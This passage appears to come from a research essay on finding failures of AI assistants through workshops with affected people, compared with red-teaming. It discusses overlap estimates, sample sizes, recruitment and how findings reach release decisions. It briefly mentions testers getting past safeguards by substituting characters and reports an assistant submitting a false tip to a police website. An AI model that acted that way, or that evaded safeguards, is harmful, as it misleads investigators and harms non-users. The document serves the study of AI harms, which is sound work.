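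Researchers therefore compare workshops with whatever evidence is available. In San Francisco, the comparison was with earlier research on voice assistants. Ungless and colleagues used their own probing, and a study that simulated stakeholders for a companion chatbot used a list from people playing developers.

These substitutes for developers' own testing can make a workshop look more or less original than it is. The research literature includes harms that perhaps no developer has tested for, so comparing a workshop with it can understate the workshop's originality. Probing by researchers who belong to the community can do the same. In Ungless and colleagues' study, for example, the complaint about refusals counts as an overlap, though a commercial red team might have missed it. A brainstorm by people who have never worked on the product probably overstates a workshop's originality, because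 real testers have watched the system fail.

Even with full access to the developer's records, a researcher would have to decide what counts as a missed harm. The red team may never have thought of the failure, or a tester may have found it and kept quiet, as some contracted experts did. The team may also have read the assistant's reply and decided that it broke no rule, in which case the workshop contributes a different judgement of a known behaviour. A final report would not distinguish these cases, so the researcher would need the testers' conversations and notes.

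Red teams may also know more about ordinary users than their critics assume. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user accidentally triggers it than when an attacker extracts it. They complain that most safety research assumes an attacker, and they describe two of their own cases in which the user need not be one. A company with testers like these may already have found some of the failures a workshop would identify.

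*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) offers a broader comparison, between the risks that developers reported and the harms that the news recorded.

| Kind of risk | Share of developers' risks | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, failures and limitations of the AI system | 37% | 24% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | over 44% | 27% |
| Everything else, including privacy, over-reliance and economic harm | under 19% | about 49% |

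The last row follows from the other two by subtraction. It suggests that developers think too little about what happens around a system, a subject many workshop participants raise. But the figures cover many systems and compare the share of each category in two lists. A developer who devotes 5 percent of a long list to privacy may still have listed every privacy failure that a workshop would find. The recorded harms also depend on what journalists chose to report, which may differ from what affected people would say.

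### A fair experiment

A better test would have two sets of teams examine the same unreleased assistant. Affected people would hold workshops about it, and professional red-teamers would attack it. Both sets would get the same description of the product and the same number of working hours, including preparation, and neither would see the other's results. Each set would need several teams so that one unusually talkative team could not decide the outcome.

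An editor would then rewrite every finding in the same form, stating what a person does, what the assistant does and who gets hurt. This would help hide whether a finding came from a sticky note or the transcript of an attack. Coders who did not know the source would then merge duplicates using a rule written in advance.

Next, testers from neither side would try to reproduce each finding by sending the assistant the relevant requests many times. Some findings could not be tested this way, such as the risk that relatives leave an older person's care to the device. The testers should class these as untested rather than false, because identifying such harms is much of the purpose of workshops.

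People from both sides would then rate the severity of every finding, again without knowing its source. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes research in which men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did, and Black and white participants also differed. The paper warns that a majority vote can leave out the views of the people most exposed to a harm, so the experiment should report the two sides' ratings separately.

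A study comparing workshops with developers would also need many raters. *Farsight* (2024), an evaluation of a tool that suggests harms to people building AI products, used seven raters with experience in responsible AI. Three of them scored each of 989 harms. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If specialists with similar jobs agree so little, an average of three scores is a very unreliable measure of a harm's severity.

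Equal hours make the comparison fair but artificial, because some red teams work for six months and use automated attacks, while few workshops last longer than a day. A red team could find fewer failures than the workshops in 40 hours and still, by the release date, find every failure the workshops found. The developer should therefore also compare the workshops' findings with everything its testers had found by the time the product was ready, to see what it would have missed without the workshops.

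### Estimating what both sides missed

The experiment could also give a rough estimate of how many failures nobody found, using the overlap calculation that Potts and colleagues applied to the two London risk lists. In an invented example, the workshops have 40 confirmed findings, the red team has 60, and 12 appear on both lists.

The red team found 12 of the workshops' 40 failures, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the failures in the assistant, then its 60 findings are 30 percent of the total, which must be 200. As a formula:

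N = (n1 × n2) / m = (40 × 60) / 12 = 200

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of failures that each side found, m is the number they share, and N is the estimated total. Together they found 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different failures, which leaves about 112 undiscovered. The workshops' added yield, the number of failures they found that the red team missed, is 28 and does not depend on the estimate.

The estimate assumes that the red team was as likely to find the failures the workshops found as any others. This is doubtful when the workshops and the red team look in different places. Suppose the assistant has only 120 failures, half of which occur in everyday use and half only under attack.

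| Kind of failure | True total | Workshops found | Red team found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In everyday use | 60 | 36 | 15 | 9 |
| Under attack | 60 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| All | 120 | 40 | 60 | 12 |

The formula gives the correct total for everyday failures alone, (36 × 15) / 9 = 60, and for failures under attack alone, (4 × 45) / 3 = 60. But it still gives 200 for the bottom row. The two sides shared few findings because they specialised, and this small overlap makes the formula overestimate the number of failures that remain, which is only 32.

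Coders could sort the findings by kind and make a separate estimate for each, but the counts soon become too small to give reliable estimates. If the "under attack" row had two shared findings instead of three, its estimate would rise from 60 to 90. Similarly, if strict coders accepted only 8 of the 12 matches overall, the estimated total would rise from 200 to 300.

Workshops and red-teaming may find few of the same failures because many failures remain undiscovered, in which case more testing of either kind will help. Or the two methods may find different kinds of failures, in which case more hours of red-teaming will not replace the workshops.

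### Whether a stranger or a language model would do as well

If the workshops did find failures that the red team missed, the reason might be that the participants were new to the product, not the experience they brought. Testers who have worked on a product for months may stop noticing its faults, and any newcomer might point them out. A language model might too, at much lower cost.

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) provide some support for this explanation. They built AHA!, a tool that takes a description of an AI system, lists people it could affect, and writes short scenarios in which it makes a mistake. Each scenario ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "you may be harmed because". They tried the tool on five imaginary systems that sort or judge people and messages, none of them an assistant. For every scenario, they collected three completions from crowdworkers and three from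 GPT-3, an early language model, then counted the different kinds of harm for each affected role.

| Imaginary system | Crowd | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening workplace messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating online content | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Approving loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

None of the differences between the crowd and GPT-3 was statistically significant. The crowd added between 2.7 and 5.5 kinds of harm per role to GPT-3's list, and GPT-3 added about as many to the crowd's. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the two together cover more than either alone. But the combined list had six answers per scenario while each separate list had three, and a combined list can never be shorter than its parts. A second crowd of the same size might have added as many kinds of harm to the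 first crowd's list as GPT-3 did.

The study shows that even an old language model can match crowdworkers at naming broad kinds of harm. It provides much less evidence about affected people, because the crowdworkers came from a general online platform and only 15 percent of those who answered the question believed that AI had harmed them. Counting kinds of harm also hides detail. Losing a week's pay and losing a home could both count as "economic strain", so a participant's knowledge of exactly how a mistake leads to an eviction would not raise the score.

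Buçinca and colleagues also showed the tool's results to nine people with expertise in responsible AI, who had first brainstormed on their own. All nine pointed to sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. One said, "I would not have thought about content moderators. And I should have." Another worried that teams would spend their time sorting through a huge list. The tool had produced 4,113 answers for five systems, though only 7 percent were nonsense or did not describe a harm.

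*Farsight* suggests that developers miss some harms out of habit. Its 42 participants worked at Google, half as software engineers. They spent ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser, then worked on a second product with help, then listed the harms of an article summariser unaided. Some had help from the full tool, which shows related news stories and suggests uses, affected people and harms. They named 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who used a simpler version named 3.0 more. Participants who read a written guide, which included Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, did no better than before.

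Before using the tool, most participants started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterward, many more started from who would use the product and in what situation. A session of at most 25 minutes therefore changed how they thought, even though no affected person was in the room. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted, or whether affected people would have named the extra harms. Likelihood and severity scores did not change, but the raters agreed so little that a real change would have been hard to see.

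AI help seems less useful when the aim is to find failures. In Govers and colleagues' companion chatbot workshops, teams with an AI tool produced 48 percent more entries than teams without one, but only 16 of the 79 extra entries were risks. The rest were 39 benefits and 24 remedies.

The results of *ECHO*, by Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, cannot settle the question. The researchers asked 251 students, mostly in science and technology, to read scenarios about biased systems for diagnosis or hiring and choose up to two harms for each. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, but the researchers pooled its answers with the students' and left the comparison for later work. That comparison would show whether the students and the model chose alike, but not which was more original, because both chose from a fixed list.

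In the pooled answers, the harms students chose varied with context. When a diagnostic system relied on a poorly fitted model, students chose damage to health or well-being in 80 percent of the answers about patients. For job applicants, lost opportunities were the most common choice for most kinds of bias. But the students were guessing on behalf of patients, developers and hospitals, and some chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence.

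Evidence against the rival explanation comes mainly from how people judge replies. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, for example, describes hostility that is subtle. In Google's experiment, members of the targeted groups judged replies to be hate speech more often than outsiders did, but they were no better at getting the model to produce it.

The rival explanation is therefore probably right about broad categories. An organiser who only wants to identify concerns such as privacy and over-reliance would do better to ask a language model. The explanation is less convincing for details such as the clothing brands that don't make binders in the largest sizes, or the false drug test in the record of someone in recovery. A current model might produce these too, among thousands of other suggestions, but someone would have to recognise which ones mattered.

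The fair experiment could test this by adding a group of outsiders, who would go through the same workshop as the affected group, and a current language model, which would work from the same product description. If the outsiders added as much as the affected group, an outside perspective would be enough. If the model also added as much, the developer could use the workshop only to judge and correct the model's list.

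### What each method cannot find

Red-teamers find technical exploits that no workshop would predict. Microsoft's testers mention attackers who get past safeguards by substituting characters in a forbidden word. Whether such a trick works depends on how a particular model processes text, so the only way to find out is to try it, and experience of poverty or prejudice is not much help.

Workshops are also poorly suited to finding dangerous capabilities. Participants could reasonably fear that an assistant will help someone make a weapon, but they could not judge whether its instructions would work. Judging that takes specialists with time and access to the model. According to Feffer and colleagues, expert teams sometimes receive a version of the model without its safeguards, which shows what it could do if someone removed them. A developer would have good reason not to give that version to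 the public.

Automated red-teaming can also uncover rare failures, since one model can send another far more requests than a person could. But a program then has to flag the bad replies. Feffer and colleagues point out that developers often train these programs on existing collections of offensive conversations, so the programs detect only the kinds of offence in those collections. They would probably never flag a polite refusal to discuss gender identity. A workshop could improve the red-teaming by identifying other harms for these programs to detect.

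Workshops are better suited than red teaming to finding harms that can occur even when nothing is wrong with the assistant's replies. For example, relatives may withdraw from someone's care, young people may lose touch with their elders, or specialists may lose their skills. A red team that examines only the assistant will not see these harms. Testers could add them to their list after reading about them, but they would still have no reply to mark as a failure.

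Workshops can also challenge developers' assumptions about who a product can harm. In *Farsight*, the tool's list of possible harms included that students without access to a maths-tutoring app might feel left behind. Some of the Google participants considered this important, while others did not think a product could harm people who never used it. A language model can list such a harm, but reviewers may dismiss it if they all use the product.

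Finding some failures takes both workshops and red-teaming. Someone who has lived with a controlling partner can predict that he will unlock her phone and question her chatbot, but she may not know which wording would get it to repeat what she told it in confidence. A red-teamer could find that wording in an afternoon but might never have thought to pose as the partner.

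## Who takes part, and how many people are enough

A workshop can identify the scenario in which a jealous partner questions the chatbot only if someone who has lived with such a partner attends. Many of the studies described so far had 20 participants or fewer, nearly all of them volunteers. Whether that number is enough depends on what the organisers want to claim.

### Existence and prevalence

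One credible report can establish an existence claim, which is a claim that an assistant can fail in a certain way. If a single user saves a conversation in which the assistant refuses a harmless question, and a tester gets the same refusal, the failure exists, even if the user was a volunteer, was angry, or was unlike everyone else in the group.

A participant's memory of a conversation is weaker evidence than a saved copy of it. A fear, such as the one in San Francisco about planted urine results, is only something for testers to check.

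A small group of volunteers cannot establish a prevalence claim, meaning a claim that a failure is common or matters more to the wider group than other failures do. Nine of the 13 people in San Francisco named privacy as the most important ethical issue. Even if they had been a random sample of older people in the city, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from 39 to 91 percent. They were members of one senior centre who had agreed to attend a workshop about technology, so the real uncertainty is larger.

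Sticky-dot votes have the same limit. The behaviours that Ungless and colleagues' 20 experts ranked highest are worth testing early, but the vote is poor evidence of how trans and nonbinary people in general would rank them.

### The chance that anyone mentions a failure

Even for an existence claim, somebody has to raise the failure. Suppose a share *p* of an affected group knows of it, and the organisers pick *n* people from the group at random. Each person has a probability of 1 − *p* of not knowing. The probability that none of them knows is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one person knows is therefore

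1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 percent of a group know of a failure, a workshop with 20 participants drawn at random from that group has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of including at least one person who knows of it. If only 1 percent know of it, the chance falls to 18 percent. For a 95 percent chance of including someone who knows, the organisers would need 59 participants in the first case and 299 in the second.

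The formula assumes that everyone who knows of the failure mentions it, which is optimistic. It also assumes that participants' knowledge is independent. Ten friends who attend the same clinic may all know of a problem there or all be unaware of it, so they count as fewer than ten independent participants.

### When the people who know stay away

Volunteers are not a random sample, and the harm that organizers want to learn about may keep the people it affects from volunteering. For example, a woman whose partner reads her messages cannot easily answer an advertisement for a workshop about controlling partners. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, cite surveys in which the people most exposed to harm from AI, such as those on low incomes, were the least likely to engage with the subject.

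Self-selection can make a workshop much less likely to include someone who knows of the failure. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 know of it, and only 4 percent of them would come if invited, compared with 20 percent of the other 950. That gives two willing participants who know and 190 who do not. The share who know falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, and the chance that a workshop of 20 includes at least one of them falls from 64 percent to about 19 percent.

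| Participants | 20% know | 5% know | 1% know | 5% know, but they are a fifth as likely to attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 18% | 19% |
| 60 | over 99% | 95% | 45% | 47% |
| 300 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% | 96% |

More participants can make up for reluctance, though this costs more. But if the people who know about a failure never attend, every entry in the last column becomes zero, and no number of participants is enough. Organisers worried about coverage should therefore ask who could not or would not come before asking how many more people to invite.

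### Estimating what nobody mentioned

The organisers can also use their own results to judge how much they missed. The overlap calculation needs two lists, but a method from the ecologist Anne Chao needs only one group, as long as the organisers record how many people raised each failure. If many failures were each raised by only one person, the next person would probably add more. If almost every failure was raised by several people, the list is probably close to complete.

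Chao's estimate, known as Chao1, is

total = observed + f1² / (2 × f2)

where f1 is the number of items that exactly one person raised and f2 the number that exactly two people raised. Suppose participants write down 40 different failures, of which 18 came from one person and 6 from two. The formula adds 18² / (2 × 6) = 27, for a total of 67. About 27 failures that such participants could have named are missing from the list.

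Ecologists treat the estimate as a minimum, because some items may be so rare that the counts barely reflect them. The estimate also depends on how coders merge duplicates. If they decided that eight of the items named by only one person were four pairs of duplicates, the list would shrink to 36, with ten items from one person and ten from two. Those four merges would lower the estimate by 26, to 36 + 10² / (2 × 10) = 41.

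Silent writing at the start matters here too, because a failure that one person announces and three others copy down will look well known. The formula can only estimate what people like the participants know. A failure known only to people who never attend won't be written down, so it doesn't affect f1 or f2.

### Rules of thumb from interviews and usability tests

Researchers who conduct interviews usually aim for saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the term in 1967 for researchers building a theory, and others later applied it to interviews in general.

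*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a team that analysed 60 interviews and had reached saturation by the twelfth. The team warned that its participants were fairly alike and its questions narrow. Research across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40 interviews. The review also describes a common stopping rule, under which researchers analyse perhaps ten interviews and then continue until three in a row produce nothing new.

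*How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) counted 7,407 interviews in 427 papers, an average of just over 17 per paper. Workshops of about 20 people look respectable by this standard. The review also found that many researchers never explained why their number was sufficient. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) notes that there is no agreed minimum.

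But interviewers mostly look for themes, which are much broader than failure modes. A dozen people will almost certainly mention privacy but may well not mention that appointment messages go to a former husband. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* describes how statisticians used the same reasoning as the formula above to show that small samples pick up only the most widespread ideas.

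A stopping rule can therefore end a search too soon. Suppose 30 failures are still missing, and each is known to 1 percent of the group. If knowing one failure is independent of knowing another, there is a 40 percent chance that the next three people will mention none of them, and the organisers would then stop with all 30 undiscovered.

Some researchers instead count the distinct ideas in a first set of interviews and stop when the next few add no more than 5 percent to that number. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of student placements in Australian aged care homes, the first family carer contributed 22 new ideas and the fifth contributed none. The rule suits a study meant to describe what carers generally think. But in a search for failures, two new items after a first set of 40 would meet the 5 percent limit, even if one of the two was the most dangerous on the list.

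A well-known rule in usability testing sets the number even lower, at five users. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer's *A mathematical model of the finding of usability problems* (1993) found that one test user exposed a given problem about 31 percent of the time on average. By the formula above, five users then have an 84 percent chance of exposing it, and "five users are enough" became a slogan. Later studies showed that the share of problems five users find depends heavily on the product and on chance. In Jared Spool and Will Schroeder's *Testing web sites* (2001), the first five users found only about 35 percent of the problems. In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), Laura Faulkner repeatedly drew groups of five from 60 users, and the groups found anywhere from 55 to 99 percent of the known problems.

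Usability problems are easy to find because everyone performs the same task on the same screen. An assistant's failures often depend on a person's job, health or family, so the share of people who can report a given failure is usually far below 31 percent. If that share is 5 percent, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of five users can report it.

Some methodologists would not look for a single correct number of participants. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes "information power", the idea that a study needs fewer people when its aim is narrow, its participants know the subject well and the conversations go deep. The US Food and Drug Administration also declines to recommend a number in its guidance on questionnaires for patients, quoted in *Pragmatic Estimation of Sample Size for Number of Interviews for PRO development*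 (2023), and puts more weight on the quality of the interviews and the diversity of the patients. This is sensible advice for finding failure modes too, provided the organisers do not use it to excuse a small group chosen for convenience.

### How researchers found their participants

Kim and colleagues advertised their study of prejudice against regional graduates on two Korean online platforms, one for professionals and one for students, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants described how the stereotype had made them feel and completed a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. Seven showed signs such as disturbed sleep or hypervigilance. The researchers turned these seven away because the session might traumatise them again, gave them information about counselling, and chose 20 of the remaining 110.

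The exclusion was right, given how much the session distressed even those who passed the screening. But it also removed the people whom the prejudice may have hurt most, along with anything only they knew. A separate private interview, with a counsellor and no chatbot, might recover some of that knowledge without asking them to provoke insults. Of the 20 people who took part, 14 were women and none was over 38. Two participants said the stereotype did not make them uncomfortable at all.

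Basoah and colleagues used snowball recruitment, in which people pass a notice on to their contacts. The lead researcher shared a survey through a personal network, large group chats for Black Americans in Seattle and university channels. Of the 172 people who answered, 71 qualified and 10 completed the storytelling workshops. All ten were under 35, eight had a bachelor's degree, and all had used AI writing tools, since the researchers required some familiarity with them. A notice that starts with a university researcher's contacts tends to reach people like these. The workshops may still have produced good stories, but they included none from older adults.

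Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues (2026), in *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities*, worked through a youth arts organisation in Ocean View, a low-income township in Cape Town where the apartheid government resettled people it had forced from their homes. The organisation's leaders helped plan the study, led sessions and co-wrote the paper. The leaders invited people they had long known who were free on all three dates.

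Each workshop took six or seven hours on a weekend. Twenty-four people came to the first, 18 to the second and 12 to the third. The researchers did not replace those who left, because they wanted the group to build on shared experience. If 5 percent of residents know of a failure, the chance that at least one participant knows of it fell from 71 percent in the first workshop to 46 percent in the third, when participants designed systems for the whole community. People with less free time were probably more likely to drop out, so the loss may not have been random.

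The partnership brought local knowledge to the testing. One resident artist designed a chatbot that answers in Afrikaaps, the local way of speaking, and the group tried it with questions such as how to get from the police station to the clinic. An outside tester could ask the same question but would struggle to judge the answer or its wording.

### People who never open the assistant

Most recruitment notices are aimed at users, which leaves out people who only receive what an assistant produces. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, October 2026). The tip ended up in spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

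That tip could have harmed people who had never used Claude. A detective might have spent days on it, and a victim's relatives might have heard there was news. Anyone named in a false tip could become a suspect. Non-users were also the people harmed in most of the incidents Li and colleagues classified.

Organisers could find such people by listing everything the assistant can send, book, post or submit, and asking who deals with it at the other end. For an assistant that can fill in web forms, the list would be very long, but a workshop needs only a few varied examples. A police officer who reads tips, a doctor's receptionist and the owner of a small restaurant would each know the problems a plausible false message causes them. They would not need to have used an assistant, but somebody would have to show them briefly what one can do.

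Users can try to speak for these people, but they do so in general terms. In a large American survey about who would suffer most from an AI system, common answers were "all people", the poor, and minorities or vulnerable people, which are too broad to help a tester much.

### Writing alone, in large numbers

An online exercise can reach hundreds of people for the cost of one good workshop. Kieslich and colleagues asked people in the United States to write a story of about 300 words on the effects of a personal chatbot, set in their own society five years in the future. They could choose good or bad effects, and afterwards explained why those effects mattered to them. The task took 45 minutes on average and paid $9.75, with a $2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories.

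The researchers recruited 135 people through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online studies. They discarded 15 stories that were not about personal chatbots. Software flagged another 16 as probably written by a language model, and 14 of those writers withdrew when the researchers contacted them. That left 106 stories, some of which described more than one kind of effect.

| Kind of effect | Stories | Share of 106 |
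|---|---|---|
| Good for individuals | 47 | 44% |
| Bad for individuals | 40 | 38% |
| Bad for society | 26 | 25% |
| Good for society | 5 | 5% |

The bad effects included lost skills, isolation, privacy violations and unemployment. Kieslich and colleagues were also interested in the "long tail" of effects that hardly anyone mentioned. One writer thought chatbots would lead people to abandon religion, and another foresaw fewer births as people withdrew from each other. The researchers suggest following up these rarely mentioned effects in workshops with the people concerned, such as religious groups.

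Most of the writers worried more about society's dependence on chatbots than about chatbots malfunctioning, so the stories contain few failures that a tester could look for. The format also limits coverage, because each person wrote only one story and someone who knows of a failure may write about something else. With 106 people, a failure that 5 percent of people know of has a better than 99 percent chance of appearing if everyone who knows of it mentions it. If only one in ten of them writes about it, the chance is 41 percent.

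Surprisingly, 59 percent of white writers described bad effects, compared with 44 percent of the others, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. People who reported more discrimination described good effects less often (39 percent against 51 percent), but that difference was not significant. Kieslich and colleagues call these results exploratory, which may still overstate their strength. They tested nine characteristics against two outcomes and found one significant result, about as many as they could expect by chance from 18 tests.

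Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, chose participants more carefully. They also used Prolific, but set a quota of 30 people for each combination of five ethnic categories and two age bands. The 295 people who responded read about "Tech-X", a fictional system much like today's chatbots, and a far more capable version five to ten years away. They listed uses for both and picked the one that AI would change most.

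Each participant then described the benefits of that use, the harm if someone misused the system, the harm if it worked badly, and who would suffer. They rated the harms on a scale with fixed reference points, from jaywalking through theft and arson to terrorism. They then imagined that nobody ever developed the system for this use, listed the good and bad results, and decided whether developers should go ahead.

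People gave different answers when asked separately about misuse and malfunction. For misuse, 35 percent of answers mentioned social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, and 17 percent mentioned physical harm. For malfunction, the share mentioning physical harm rose to 30 percent, since many people had chosen medical uses. A workshop could easily ask both questions.

Mun and colleagues compared the harms the public named with an expert taxonomy. The public named some harms the taxonomy lacked, including a loss of trust in institutions such as medicine. The taxonomy included others that the public seldom raised, such as environmental damage and the treatment of workers who label data. Neither list is a test plan for developers, and many of the public's answers were too broad to test, such as "More people would be hurt."

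In the end, 83 percent wanted their chosen use developed. The losses people expected without the system predicted this decision better than the harms they expected from it. Someone can therefore describe a serious failure and still approve of the product, so organisers should not take approval to mean that participants found little wrong.

Answers varied somewhat with background. Women were less likely than men to favour development, and people who knew more about AI were more likely to. Older participants rated the harms of both developing and not developing the system as larger. Education and political leaning made no significant difference. These correlations were all below 0.3, so each characteristic explained less than a tenth of the variation. Participants had also chosen different uses to judge, which could explain part of the variation. The published comparison does not cover ethnicity,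 although the researchers recruited participants by ethnicity.

Three people coded about a quarter of the answers by hand, and GPT-4 coded the rest. GPT-4's agreement with the human coders ranged from moderate to very good. A model that sorts answers into existing categories is likely to miss unusual answers that fit none of them, and these are often the ones a tester wants. An organiser using this method to look for failures should have a person read every answer, which is manageable for 300 short answers.

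Both studies reached only fluent English speakers in the United States who were comfortable with an online platform. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that people with few digital skills were missing, and recommend face-to-face workshops to reach them.

### Reaching people who do not volunteer

Purposive recruitment means choosing people for what they are likely to know. The quotas in *Particip-AI* are a mild form of it. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population, a random sample of 300 will include about six of its members, while a quota could include 30. If a tenth of that group know of a failure, the chance of hearing about it rises from 47 percent with six members to 96 percent with 30. Overall percentages from the quota sample no longer describe the population, but this matters only for claims about prevalence.

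The weakness of choosing participants for their experience is that organisers have to guess which experience will matter. For example, they would invite survivors of controlling relationships only if they had already thought of controlling partners as a risk. Organisers could keep some places for people chosen at random or by earlier participants, who might bring knowledge that nobody expected.

Repeated sessions help most when they bring in new people. Three workshops with 20 different people each have a 95 percent chance of including someone who knows of a failure that 5 percent of people know about. If those people are a fifth as likely to attend as others, the chance falls to 47 percent. Moving one session to an evening, or to a place with childcare, might therefore help more than adding a fourth session at the usual time. Bringing back the same people, as in Ocean View, instead gives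 them time to learn about the technology, and they may come to trust the organisers enough to mention what they first left out.

Community organisations can reach people who would ignore an advertisement, and developers should pay them for the work. But a partner invites people it knows, so residents who have fallen out with it will not be there, and those who attend may not criticise a service that it runs. Working with two or three partners whose members seldom meet would reduce the problem. The partner can also change the activities. Basoah and colleagues cite critics who found that craft supplies, which are common in design workshops, can strike Black participants as childish and irrelevant to their lives. People who expect to be patronised may not come back for the second session.

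Simulated participants, like those in Zhou and colleagues' study, cost almost nothing, but they cannot credibly report that a failure has happened because they have never experienced one. Their answers about a group are also based only on what people have written about it. A better use of the model is to list everyone an assistant might affect, so that organizers can invite real people from that list.

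### The charge of token participation

Some critics object to how AI companies and researchers use participation, regardless of how many people attend. Sloane, Moss and colleagues, in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation points to its consultations to make a product look fair. They note that people already do much unrecognised work for AI systems, such as labelling data, and that a short consultation can extract more of it. They also distrust methods meant to work at any scale and in any place, a description that fits online surveys.

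In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues ask who benefits from participation. They see promise in it but worry that companies will co-opt it and that people will confuse it with simply including more kinds of people. One of their examples is a Māori effort in which the community decides what happens to the recordings of its language that it contributes. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed recent projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people about limited parts of a system and few shared decisions with them.

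Much of this applies to the studies described here. In Ocean View, participants received about $18 for attending all the workshops, plus $12 of mobile phone credit. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a distressing session of two hours or more. Ungless and colleagues paid $750, which shows that a large company can treat participants as it would treat other experts.

Defenders of these workshops can answer that they aim only to find failures. A participant who has no say over the product can still accurately report a fault that injures somebody, even if the company spent little to get the report. Sharing control also takes months and reaches few people, so a developer that had to offer it to everyone it consulted might consult nobody. Many participants, including most of those in the Korean study, also value the work.

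This answer works for claims that a failure exists, but 20 volunteers cannot support a company's claim that a workshop shows the community's approval. Token participation can also make the search for failures less effective. Basoah and colleagues point out that people with reason to distrust researchers may tell them what they think the researchers want to hear. Suppose 5 percent of people know of a failure, and distrust keeps half of them from mentioning it. The chance of hearing about it from 20 people then falls from 64 percent to 40 percent, about the same as with 10 people who all mention what they know.

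## How findings reach a release decision

Several people can stop a workshop finding before it changes the product, often for reasons that seem sensible to them. People who distrust a developer might speak more freely if they could see what happened to an earlier workshop's findings.

### One finding inside a company

This example is invented, and developers arrange these steps in different ways. A company plans to let its companion chatbot remember past conversations. Six weeks before release, it holds a workshop with people who have left controlling partners. One participant says her former husband used to unlock her phone while she slept and would have asked the chatbot what she had said about him.

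In the report, the facilitator writes: "Someone else opens the app on the user's phone and asks what she has said about him. The chatbot tells him." If the facilitator had written only "privacy concerns about partners", the finding would probably have gone no further than the report.

*Reproduction.* A tester tells the chatbot that she plans to leave her husband, then poses as the husband in a new conversation. In 50 attempts with different wordings, the chatbot reveals the plan 31 times. A rarer fault could easily be missed at this step. If the chatbot revealed the plan only once in 50 attempts on average, a tester who tried 20 times would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing the fault and closing the report.

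To rate severity, the tester looks for the rule the chatbot broke. The company's policy forbids revealing one account's data to another, but only one account is involved here, so under the policy the memory worked as intended. A failure defined by stakeholders is especially likely to be lost at this step because it may not fit any policy category. Even if the tester rates it, the score may be low because nobody at the company knows how many users live with such a partner.

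A team has to take ownership of the problem. The memory team calls it a phone security issue, while the security team points out that nobody broke into anything. If neither team accepts it, the report stays open past the release date.

An engineer suggests asking for a passcode before the chatbot repeats anything about a relationship. The product manager thinks this would irritate most users and prefers a setting that hides chosen conversations, which users would have to find and turn on. The company could also accept the risk, meaning that someone with authority decides the remaining danger is tolerable.

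*Release.* The executive who approves the launch sees a summary of open problems. This one appears as "medium, mitigated", and nobody tells the participants.

If each of the five steps before release let through four findings in five, about a third would reach the release decision. Of the 28 failures that the workshops added in the invented comparison with a red team, about nine would remain. Some of the others would be dropped for good reason, such as a fear about a feature the chatbot does not have. But a company that records only the final list cannot tell these from findings that were dropped because no team wanted them.

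### What companies do with the people they consult

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares official advice with practice in companies. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to shift decision-making power, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

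The practitioners consulted people mainly for commercial reasons. Fifty-eight percent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48 percent wanted to make the product easier to use, while 11 percent wanted to give some agency to the people affected. Typical users took part in 58 percent of the projects. About 42 of the 130 respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, but only about 14 had involved any such people. Respondents who expected an effect on non-users were not significantly more likely to involve them, though the survey could have missed a modest difference because the numbers were small.

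Consultation also tended to come late, often as a test of a prototype. None of the ten interviewees had decided a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect, and nearly all said management had set it. In the invented example, participants could ask for a passcode, but nobody had consulted them on whether the chatbot should have a memory.

Nearly half of the interviewees said the main challenge was getting colleagues to act on what stakeholders had said. One had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group, but management's response concerned only the company's reputation. Management would "do a bit" if bad press threatened the numbers, in effect rating the severity of the risks by the harm to the company.

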